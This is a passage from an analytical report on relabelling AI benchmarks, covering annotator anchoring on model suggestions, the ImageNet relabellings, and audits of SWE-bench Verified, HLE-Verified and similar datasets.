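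The radiologists who answered before seeing the model's answers agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, perhaps because they had anchored on their own first answers. They rarely revised those answers, and they took no longer overall than the group that saw the model's answers from the start. That group did slightly better because the model was more accurate than the radiologists.

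Other tests of this approach have given mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier studies. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, slightly improved accuracy in another, and made no difference in the third. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which none of three measures meant to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced bias.

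Showing people an anchor later seems to weaken its influence on their numerical estimates without removing it. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants who saw the anchor before the background information moved an average of 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68% of the way.

Asking annotators for a blind answer first also records what they would say without the suggestion, which can't be recovered if they see it from the start. The team can use the blind answers to calculate agreement, count how many people changed their minds, and check whether they moved towards correct suggestions more often than towards wrong ones. The team can also require a reason for each change, such as a detail in the picture or a rule in the guidelines. This should discourage people from deferring to the model, though none of these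 experiments tested it.

Two recent benchmark teams used blind answers without testing their effect:

- Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, relabelled short texts in 11 languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The main annotators decided without considering the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team reports that models helped to find cases people had overlooked.
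- Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, asked three annotators to write their own marking criteria and grade answers before they saw any automatic criteria or scores.

Annotators may need to be shielded from other information as well as suggested labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) compared a person's decisions about whether job advertisements offered remote work, made with and without seeing the salary. The relationship between pay and the person's decisions was about three times as steep when the salary was visible, though the difference was not conclusive. By the same reasoning, annotators should not know which system would gain from a changed label.

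Existing labels also influence language models used as second reviewers. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that showing model judges the label already attached to an item prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and changed 10% of their correct judgements to the wrong label. Warning the models to disregard the label did not reduce the overall effect. A team that wants an independent opinion from a model needs to remove the existing label from its input.

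### Hiding the source and shuffling the options

Hiding where a suggestion came from has little effect if annotators still see only one suggestion. Annotators in Berzak and colleagues' experiment did not know whether they were correcting a person or a parser, but their answers still leaned towards the parser's. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators often adopted GPT-4's labels whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Hiding the source might still reduce differences between people who trust AI and people who do not, but Beck and colleagues always described their suggestions as coming from an AI, so they did not test this.

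Hiding where labels came from should reduce anchoring more when several rival labels appear together in random order, because the annotator then has no single answer to approve. The TACRED menu and the second ImageNet review by Kisel and colleagues both hid the labels' sources, but neither team had a comparison group, so the effect on anchoring remains unmeasured. A simple experiment could measure it by showing some annotators a model's answer marked as such, and others the same answer unmarked among several plausible alternatives.

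### Taking suggestions from models outside the comparison

A team can avoid giving one competitor an obvious advantage by taking suggested labels from a model it will not score. The experiment by Berzak and colleagues shows how much this might help. On average, a parser scored 6.3 points higher on the key made from its own output than on the human-based key, and 2.5 points higher on the key made from its rival's output. Changing the source of the suggestions therefore removed about three fifths of the gain.

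The rest came from answers the parsers shared. Language models also share many answers, as the agreement between GPT-4 and Llama suggests, so one model's suggestions can raise the scores of other models trained on similar data. A newer version of the suggesting model would probably benefit most. The team can publish which models supplied suggestions, so that people who later test a related model know its score may be too high.

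Using several models could also save work. Berzak and colleagues propose, but did not test, a procedure in which annotators review the labels on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. The two parsers in their experiment agreed on the head and relation of 87% of words, which would leave only about one word in eight to label from scratch. This would remove the suggestions that most harmed quality, but models would still get an advantage from shared answers.

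### Choosing a label instead of approving one

Approving a suggested label usually takes one click, while rejecting it means finding another answer, so some teams try to make the two equally demanding. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people check an AI judge's verdicts on the answers of a chatbot or similar application. Reviewers see the judge's proposed label and the passage it concerns, but must choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". The team tried the system with eight users and did not measure whether requiring reviewers to choose a label reduced anchoring.

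There is some indirect evidence for requiring the same action for every answer. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer suggestions when a rejection meant extra typing. If every answer requires the same action, annotators don't have that reason to prefer the suggested one. But the reviewers in KALEIDOSCOPE can still see the judge's choice and copy it, so the suggestion can still influence their answers.

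Beck and colleagues propose, but did not test, having some people judge whether a suggested label is right and others correct the wrong ones. The people judging would then save no work by accepting a wrong label. This arrangement would take more work overall, because two people would have to understand each rejected item.

Making suggestions easier to check may also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A box around the object, or a highlighted sentence that supports the label, makes the label easier to check than a paragraph of argument does. These cues can still draw attention away from the rest of the item, so it is safer to show them after the annotator has given a blind answer.

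## What happened when ImageNet was relabelled repeatedly

In 2020 and 2021, four research teams relabelled all or part of ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures. Kisel and colleagues compared the teams' labels for their 2024 review of ImageNet's flaws. They found that 57.2% of the pictures had been checked by at least two teams, but that the teams' labels matched on only 33% of the whole set. Labels can match only on pictures that more than one team checked, so the teams agreed on about 58% of the pictures they had in common.

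This is a strict test, because a single extra label counts as a difference. But according to the review, the labels also differ because many categories have no clear definition, so each team interpreted them in its own way. The review came from the Visual Recognition Group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, which then decided to relabel the pictures itself. Its *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K* project includes the 2024 review, a partial relabelling that the group reported in March 2026, and ReImageNet, an August 2026 relabelling of the whole validation set.

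### Categories that do not match their pictures

Some of the WordNet definitions behind ImageNet's categories overlap. A "tiger cat" is a cat with a striped coat, while a "tabby" is a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black, and many cats fit both. People also use "tiger cat" for several small wild cats of Central and South America. The pictures with this label show striped house cats, wild cats and tigers, which have their own category. Kisel and colleagues used OpenCLIP, a model that compares pictures with category names, to classify the training pictures labelled "tiger cat". It classified 57% of them as "tabby", 24% as "tiger" and only 7% as "tiger cat".

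For the same review, an expert relabelled four categories from the weasel family. The original label was right for 68% of the pictures labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and 2% of those labelled "black-footed ferret". The black-footed ferret is an endangered wild species, and 40 of the 50 validation pictures in its category show domestic ferrets instead.

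The error rate for this category depends on whether relabellers keep its original definition. Under that definition, 98% of the labels are wrong. If the category becomes "domestic ferret", as the group later renamed it, only about 20% are wrong, even though the animals are identified the same way in both cases. Two careful teams can therefore report very different error rates for the same pictures.

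Renaming a category can also change a model's score. The validation pictures in the "canoe" category show kayaks. OpenCLIP classified 48% of them correctly under the name "canoe" and 100% after the researchers changed the name to "kayak".

### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues recruited seven annotators aged between 16 and 50. None was a professional expert on the categories, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. The annotators studied ImageNet's known problems and practised on difficult categories, and the researchers checked this practice before letting anyone start the real task. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project and knew enough about machine learning to judge how renaming a category would affect the scoring of models.

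The researchers divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones, starting from WordNet's hierarchy and correcting it by hand. Half of the groups had seven categories or fewer, and the largest, birds, had 59. An annotator who works through a whole group can compare similar categories, which ImageNet's original workers could not do.

Before labelling a group, the annotators looked through the pictures in each category, consulted reference works and wrote a definition in a shared table. They fitted the definitions to the pictures. For instance, WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the spike of a grain plant, but most of the pictures show corn. The annotators and researchers discussed difficult cases in a group chat and preferred renaming a category to discarding its pictures. A shared table makes the labels consistent, but a mistake in a definition affects every picture in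 the category, and comparing the annotators' labels will not reveal it.

The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it. Their tool proposed up to five boxes from an object detector and showed OpenCLIP's top 20 predictions with example pictures, but they could ignore all of these suggestions. They could also search for evidence outside the picture. One snake had the label "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, so the snake was relabelled as a sidewinder.

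The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same two or three categories without telling them, and compared the results. These hidden control sets measured how consistent the annotators were with each other, which control items do not. The annotators sometimes noticed the overlap when they discussed a problem. Volkov and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed. Outside the control sets, only one person seems to have labelled each picture, so most slips would have gone unnoticed in the first round.

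The team also found gaps in the rules through the control sets and the group chat, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They decided to label such objects but mark them as imitations or reflections. They also marked groups of five or more objects of the same kind, objects identifiable only by reading text, and objects that a viewer notices at once. The marks allow models to be scored on each kind of picture. Among pictures with one label, the classifier EfficientNetV2 scored 9.8 points below its average on toys, drawings and other imitations. The multimodal language model Qwen3-VL scored 15.6 points above its average where the picture contained text that identified the object.

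The rules changed midway through the labelling, and when the paper appeared the annotators were still revisiting the earlier pictures under the final rules. In this round, multimodal language models suggested the labels instead of OpenCLIP, and the tool showed the definition of each suggested category. The definitions should help annotators reject wrong suggestions, but the final labels could still favour models that resemble the ones making the suggestions.

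### Error rates and scores

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 1,886 pictures (3.8%), the annotators found no object from any ImageNet category. In another 4,150 (8.3%), they found at least one such object, but not the one in the original label.

These counts are not final. The dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, gives the share of pictures with no valid label as 4.7%, which is about 450 more pictures than the paper reports. The 11.1% error rate in *Hard or Mislabeled?* is lower than 12% at least partly because Guo left out pictures the annotators were unsure about.

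The table shows how some of the models scored on the 48,114 pictures with a valid label.

| Model | Type | Original labels | Revised labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Matches pictures to category names | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
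| DINOv3 | Compares pictures with ImageNet's training set | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The three multimodal language models in the study gained 5 to 6 points, while the supervised models, which rely on ImageNet's training labels, gained at most 1.2. EVA-02 still came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth among the ten models.

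Some of the language models' gain comes from added labels rather than corrected errors. GPT-5.4 gave an acceptable answer on about 1,830 of the 4,150 pictures whose original label the annotators had rejected. Even if the original labels had marked it wrong on all 1,830, those pictures would account for only 3.8 of the 5.1 points. At least 1.3 points must therefore come from pictures where the original label was right and the annotators added another.

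EVA-02 gained almost nothing because it had already received credit for matching many labels that the annotators rejected. It matched the original label on about 43,940 pictures but gave an acceptable answer on only 42,570. Any match with a label the annotators kept counts as an acceptable answer, so at least 1,370 of the matches must have been with rejected labels. That is a third of the 4,150 labels the annotators rejected. Some of those labels may have been right after all, but a model trained on ImageNet also repeats some of the dataset's mistakes and loses points when a relabelling corrects them.

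Benchmarks that use ImageNet's categories or its method of collecting pictures have similar errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number in ImageNetV2 from pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the revised labels. On ImageNetV2, it contradicted the existing label 11.2% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNetV2's 10,000. The true number could be much higher, because the method misses wrong labels that both models also give and wrong labels on pictures where the models disagree. Anzaku and colleagues' human relabelling of ImageNetV2 put the number of wrong labels at almost 1,200.

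### A second look at the hardest pictures

The partial relabelling of March 2026 covered 625 categories, or 31,250 pictures. For 2,972 of these, annotators had found at least one valid label but rejected the original one. Kisel and colleagues had annotators review all 2,972 again. The annotators saw the original label, the first revision and the answers of two models, GPT-4o (from 2024) and SigLIP 2, in shuffled order with no sources marked. GPT-4o was told to list every ImageNet category in the picture.

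The study's main result is that annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to the existing labels, for about half of the pictures where GPT-4o had named a valid category and disagreed with the first revision. There were about 991 such pictures among those with one revised label and 530 among those with several.

| What the annotators did | One revised label | Several revised labels |
|---|---|---|
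| Replaced the first revision with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined GPT-4o's answer with the first revision | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept at least some of the first revision and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators therefore accepted GPT-4o's answer on about 780 pictures. That is 51% of the disputed pictures, 26% of the 2,972 they reviewed, and 2.5% of the 31,250 in the partial relabelling. They completely rejected the first revision on about 550 of the disputed pictures, or 18% of all the pictures they reviewed.

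GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% against the first revision to 55% against the second. Its answers were the same both times, so the increase came from changes to the labels. Both figures cover all 2,972 pictures, including those where GPT-4o had agreed with the first revision or had not named a valid category.

One explanation is that the first revision was often wrong. The pictures were hard and the annotators were not experts, so a fresh look with more candidate labels should uncover mistakes. The last row of the table supports this explanation. On about 160 pictures with one revised label, the annotators rejected both that label and GPT-4o's answer, so GPT-4o's answer cannot have drawn them away from the revised label.

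The other explanation is that GPT-4o's answer influenced the annotators, as suggestions did in the experiments on anchoring. Hiding its source would not prevent this if the answer looked plausible. When a picture already had several labels, the annotators usually added GPT-4o's answer instead of replacing one. They may have noticed another object, or accepted a doubtful label because they did not have to reject any of the others.

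The study cannot separate these explanations because the annotators saw GPT-4o's answer for every picture. Nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same label without it. The study had no comparison group, although Kisel and colleagues call it controlled. It therefore does not establish the claim by Volkov and colleagues that people and models together label better than either alone.

A comparison group could have reviewed a random half of the disputed pictures without seeing GPT-4o's answer. If its annotators still gave that answer on 45% of the pictures, the first revision would have been wrong in most cases, and the suggestion would have made little difference. If they gave it on only 10%, the suggestion would account for most of the changes. An expert would still have to check those changes, because a suggestion can also help people notice an object they had missed.

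### How far ReImageNet and ReaL agree

ReaL, from 2020, is the only relabelling besides ReImageNet that covers the whole validation set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo compared the two on the 48,912 pictures for which ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision. The table shows how many of the original labels are right or wrong under each.

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
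| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 | 43,502 |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 | 5,410 |
| Total | 41,456 | 7,456 | 48,912 |

The two relabellings agree on 42,062 pictures, or 86%. Because most of the original labels are right, someone who approved all of them without looking would agree with ReImageNet more often, on 89% of the pictures.

Kappa corrects for this. Two sets of judgements with these totals would agree by chance on 0.889 × 0.848 + 0.111 × 0.152 = 0.771 of the pictures, so

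kappa = (0.860 − 0.771) / (1 − 0.771) ≈ 0.39

Only 3,008 of the 5,410 labels that are wrong under ReImageNet are also wrong under ReaL, which is 56%.

Guo's headline percentages give almost the same result. By those figures, 11.1% of labels are wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL, and the two verdicts differ on 14% of the pictures. Labels wrong under both then make up (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) / 2 = 6.4% of the total, or 58% of those wrong under ReImageNet, and kappa is 0.40. The small difference probably arises because the 15.7% also includes pictures on which ReImageNet's annotators were undecided.

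### Why they disagree

ReaL has the higher error rate mainly because its raters accepted no label for 6% of the pictures, and Guo counts the original label as wrong in those cases. On the 46,837 pictures that have a ReaL label, the original label is wrong for 9.7%. The comparable figure for ReImageNet is 8.6%.

The rates are similar, but the rejected labels often differ. ReaL gives a single label that differs from the original for 3,583 pictures. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02's answers match ReaL's labels on 30% of these pictures and ReImageNet's on 71%. They take such increases as a sign that earlier relabellings left many errors and omissions. However, EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels, so the increase may also mean that ReImageNet's annotators often accepted an original label that ReaL's raters had rejected.

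Three differences between the projects probably explain much of the disagreement.

ReaL kept ImageNet's original categories, while ReImageNet's annotators revised the definitions to fit the pictures. A ReaL rater who knows the difference between a kayak and a canoe would reject "canoe" for a picture of a kayak, and the picture would end up without a label if no other candidate fitted. A ReImageNet annotator who had renamed the "canoe" category "kayak" would accept the same picture. Such cases add to the 4,448 labels that are wrong only under ReaL.

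Several differences between ReaL and ReImageNet contribute to the 2,402 labels that are wrong only under ReImageNet. Beyer and colleagues left 25,111 pictures unreviewed when they made ReaL, so only ReImageNet's annotators could find mistakes among them. Those annotators could also choose labels that no model had suggested, and they had evidence from outside the picture, as with the sidewinder. ReaL also gave the original labels of animals an extra vote, which kept some wrong ones.

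A smaller comparison by Guo fits this explanation. Among 290 pictures that eight classifiers all misclassified, 82% of the labels that were wrong under ReImageNet were also wrong under ReaL. In a random sample of similar size, the figure was 56%. ReaL's raters had probably seen nearly all of the 290 pictures, because a model that misclassifies a picture has predicted something other than its original label.

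ReaL required its raters to be 95% certain before accepting a label, which probably made them reject some correct ones. ReImageNet's annotators were trained, could discuss an image with others, and could leave it for later.

Nobody has counted how many disagreements each of these differences caused. The 2024 review makes a good case that unclear definitions matter, but it comes from the group that later produced ReImageNet, and it does not cover ReImageNet's mistakes. A more direct test would be to have independent experts look at a random sample of a few hundred of the 6,850 disputed pictures and decide which label is right and why the projects differed.

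### What the choice of relabelling does to scores

Volkov and colleagues also scored the same models against the other relabellings. The table gives scores for two of the models and the share of original labels that each relabelling rejects. For each relabelling, it leaves out pictures that have no valid label.

| Labels | Pictures | Original label rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Lead of EVA-02 in points |
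|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 8.6% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 13.7 |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 9.7% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 2.3% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 10.9 |

Both models score almost the same with ReImageNet's labels as with ReaL's, although the two sets differ on thousands of pictures. Many of the differences evidently cancel out in the average. Either set would therefore suit researchers who want only an overall score for these models, but the choice could change the conclusions of those who study particular mistakes or choose pictures because models fail on them.

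EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18 points under the partial relabelling from Shankar and colleagues, but by 11 under the one from Tsipras and colleagues. The choice of pictures does not explain this difference, because EVA-02's lead was about 14 points on both sets when Volkov and colleagues applied ReImageNet's labels to them.

The gap is widest under the labels that keep the most original answers, which is expected if EVA-02 benefits from having learned those answers. Shankar and colleagues used experts who had studied ImageNet's fine distinctions, while Tsipras and colleagues used crowd workers, who probably rejected some correct labels for animals they did not know. Even the experts' labels needed correcting, and the version TensorFlow now distributes includes changes from the later review by Vasudevan and colleagues.

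## Checking and publishing the revised labels

A relabelling team can look for its own mistakes before anyone relies on the new labels. The table lists five checks in the order a team would normally do them.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded items of known truth | How often annotators accept wrong labels and reject right ones | Whether they do the same on harder items |
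| Blind audit of changed and unchanged labels | How many errors remain, and in which group | Errors that the auditors share with the annotators |
| Second relabelling by other people | Which labels depend on who did the work | Which team is right where they differ |
| Scores under the old and the new key | How much the revision matters to results | Whether the new labels are better |
| Rankings with and without the models whose answers annotators saw | Whether those models gain more than others | Whether they deserve the gain |

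### Seeded items of known truth

Seeded items are examples whose correct label the team already knows. The team shows some with the correct label and others with a wrong one, so it can count how often annotators reject correct labels and accept wrong ones.

Teams often use such items as an entry test. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves, and each developer had to pass a test based on those tasks before screening any others (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). But some of the crowd workers who relabelled TACRED passed an entry test and then answered at random, so it is safer to scatter seeded items through the real work.

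For *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo audited labels from ImageNet-A and from the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from sources other than ImageNet. Nobody had relabelled that half, which is mostly sketches and photographs from a collection called ObjectNet. One volunteer judged the labels of 200 pictures from each set, answering "correct", "wrong" or "unclear" without seeing any model's answer. Guo mixed in 20 repeats of earlier pictures and 30 pictures from ImageNet, 15 with a right label and 15 with a wrong one.

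The volunteer reached a decision on 29 of the 30 seeded pictures, accepting 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejecting none of the 15 right ones. These rates can correct the audit's result. Let f_w be the share of right labels that the annotator calls wrong, and f_c the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls right. The annotator rejects most of the wrong labels and a few of the right ones:

observed = true × (1 − f_c) + (1 − true) × f_w

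Solving for the true share of wrong labels gives

true = (observed − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

For the ImageNet-Hard pictures, the volunteer rejected 41% of the labels they could decide on. With f_w = 0 and f_c = 4/14 (about 0.29), the corrected share is 0.41 / 0.714, or about 57%.

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because f_c depends on only 14 pictures. Guo gives a 95% interval of 40% to 90%. Four misses in 14 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 8% to 58%, which alone would put the corrected share between 45% and 98%. With 100 wrong seeded labels and the same miss rate, the range for the corrected share would shrink to roughly 51% to 66%.

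The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because rejecting none of 15 right labels is compatible with a rate of up to 18%. If the true rate were 10%, the corrected share would be about 50% instead of 57%. Guo calculated the intervals by resampling the observed answers, and no resample of 15 acceptances can contain a rejection, so the interval probably omits this uncertainty.

More seeded pictures would still leave two problems. The seeded pictures were photographs on which ReImageNet and ReaL agree, so they were probably easier than the sketches, and the volunteer may have missed more errors on the latter. The volunteer also answered "unclear" for 57 of the 200 pictures. Before correcting for misses, the share of wrong labels would be 29% if the labels on all 57 were right and 57% if they were all wrong.

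The correction can mislead on ObjectNet. The volunteer rejected 66% of its labels, and the formula raises that figure to 92%. But ObjectNet's labels come from how the photographs were taken, so some rejected labels may be right for objects that are hard to recognise. The seeded pictures did not include this kind of false alarm.

The volunteer gave the same answer both times on all 12 repeats that they decided twice, but this doesn't show that the answers were right, because someone who misunderstands a category will make the same mistake again. Several more annotators would have to judge the same pictures to show how much the 41% depends on one person.

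### A blind audit of changed and unchanged labels

In addition to testing the annotators with seeded items, the team audits the labels they produced. It draws one random sample of items whose labels changed and another of items whose labels did not, mixes them, and gives them to auditors who see neither the original nor the revised labels. The team then compares the auditors' labels with both sets.

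Auditing only the changed labels would miss most of the remaining errors in many benchmarks. Suppose annotators changed 100 of 1,000 labels, and an audit gives these results.

| Labels | Number | Wrong, according to the audit | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Unchanged | 900 | 3% | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.5% | 35 |

The changed labels are less accurate, but more than three quarters of the remaining errors are among the unchanged ones. The sample of unchanged labels has to be fairly large because errors are rare among them. If the true error rate is 3%, an estimate from 300 labels would usually be within 2 percentage points of it.

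The second sample matters most when the team chose its items by looking at models' failures, because that selection is one-sided. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, revised a benchmark of questions about long documents after examining questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly. Zhang corrected 106 of 1,082 items but acknowledges that nobody has audited a random sample, so the benchmark's overall error rate is unknown.

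Corrections also need auditing. Researchers have published two revised versions of the test set of CoNLL-2003, the benchmark for recognising names in news text. For CoNLL++ (2019), a team corrected the whole test set by hand and changed 186 sentences (5.4%). Reiss and colleagues (2020) relied mostly on algorithms to find and correct errors, with limited checking by people. Wang and Mueller inspected both versions and found no mistakes in CoNLL++, but they estimated that about 8% of the corrections by Reiss and colleagues were wrong and that many real errors remained.

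Wang and Mueller's two examples are less clear than they suggest. In a headline about football, the original labels mark "Japan" as a location and "China" as a person. CoNLL++ labels both as locations, and Reiss and colleagues label both as organisations. Wang and Mueller count the organisation labels as wrong, but a country's name in such a headline refers to its team, so the correct label depends on what the guidelines say about teams.

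The other example ends a quotation with "said Sumitomo's Note", which most naturally means that the speaker is a person named Note who works for Sumitomo. Reiss and colleagues label "Note" as a person, while CoNLL++ treats it as an ordinary word, which Wang and Mueller consider right. If Note is a person, CoNLL++ replaced a right label with a wrong one. Wang and Mueller judged Reiss and colleagues' labels against CoNLL++, so any such mistake would make those labels look worse than they are. Auditors who had labelled the sentences without seeing either version would have avoided this problem.

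### A second relabelling by other people

A team that rereads its own labels will probably repeat its misunderstandings. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) mathematically compare asking another reviewer to approve an existing label with asking for a new one, when a shared bias may favour a wrong label.

A fresh label helps to check a revised one only if it is less affected by the bias that affected the first team, so other people should give it, preferably without seeing the first team's suggestions. Suppose a revised label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers approve it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The probability that it is right stays at 80% however many reviewers approve it. If people who have not seen the label instead arrive at it 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, one match raises the probability to 90%, and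 a second raises it to 95%.

A team's own second round of checks may miss many errors. Spider 2.0-Snow is a text-to-SQL benchmark, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. Its developers corrected 45% of the items in their first round of checks and only 5% in the second. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, later examined the 121 items with published reference queries and found errors in 62.8%. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, so part of the difference may come from a stricter standard.

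#### Three reviews of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of SWE-bench's software-repair tasks for vague descriptions and unfair automatic tests. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a task.

This rule suits a team that would rather lose good tasks than keep bad ones. If each developer independently notices 70% of the serious faults, all three will miss only 0.3^3, or 2.7%, of them. But if each also rejects 10% of the sound tasks, the rule removes 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%, of those tasks. The developers removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was probably too many. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

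| Review | Tasks examined | How the reviewers chose them | Share with serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 from SWE-bench | At random | 68.3%, all removed |
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | 40 from SWE-bench Verified | From 85 tasks that none of five leading systems solved | 35% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 138 from SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | 59.4% |

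The second row comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report by Brand and Denain (2025) for Epoch AI. They found 14 invalid tasks among the 40 and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. They deliberately judged strictly so that 10% would be an upper bound.

In the 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That is 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

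The original developers probably all missed many of the same faults. If 16% of the tasks they kept were faulty, they missed at least 7% of all faulty tasks, even if every task they removed was faulty. Three people working independently would miss that many only if each overlooked about 41% of the faults. More likely, some faults are hard for anyone to see until a model writes a working fix that the tests reject.

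The two audits of SWE-bench Verified cannot establish its overall error rate because both examined only tasks that were difficult for models. A test that accepts a faulty repair makes a task look easy, so the reviewers would rarely have seen such tasks.

#### Two reviews of the same tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, which led the company to withdraw its recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and two groups then reviewed them in parallel.

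In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own judgement from the description, tests and reference repair before they saw the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The difference was largest for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. This suggests that the first review was more cautious, but it does not show which review was more accurate. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher than both estimates.

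### Scores under the old and the new key

The next check is to score the same stored answers against both the original and the revised labels, counting gains and losses separately. Readers can use the comparison to see whether the revision matters for their purpose.

The comparison is only clear if nothing else changes. Zhang's revision of MMLongBench-Doc changed 64 answers and reworded 38 questions. It also replaced the old scoring rule, which compared strings and could reject "1358000" when the key had "1,358,000". A language model now checks whether an answer has the same meaning as the reference. Zhang therefore warns against comparing scores from the two versions. A team can also score the same answers using the old key with the new rule, which separates the effect of the rule from that of the labels. The systems have to answer any reworded questions again.

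Removing items also changes scores. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the new set was just easier, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long developers thought they would take. Success rates also rose within the groups, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones.

Yet many of the removed tasks were solvable. The developers kept 31.7% of the tasks, so solving a third of those would account for only about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 percentage points. If the 500 are typical of the tasks that passed the screening, the other 5.5 points must have come from removed tasks, which means the developers had rejected roughly a third of the tasks GPT-4o had solved.

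#### A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 very hard questions. In February 2026, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published a revised version, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Outside experts first judged each item's question, answer and explanation, and several models tried each item eight times. The company's own experts considered both kinds of evidence and approved 668 items without changes. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the company's experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are in a separate set of uncertain items.

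The eight models the team tested scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. Such gains would be expected if the corrections are right, but they are weak evidence for the corrections. Models had helped with the review and could propose corrections, so an answer that many models share may have influenced the new key. Two of the eight models also came from Alibaba, whose Qwen team took part in the revision. Outside experts could test the new key by answering a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the original or revised answers.

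*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a more cautious approach, used to make the earlier *MMLU-Redux*. Annotators checked a subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. They labelled the type of any error in each question and looked for the question's original source where they could. They also suggested right answers, but the researchers did not put these into the key. Users can therefore exclude faulty questions without having to trust new answers.

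### Rankings before and after the revision

A small change in scores can matter a lot if it changes which system comes first. The clearest example is BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark. A system's query counts as right if it returns the same result as the reference query. Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set and corrected them as follows.

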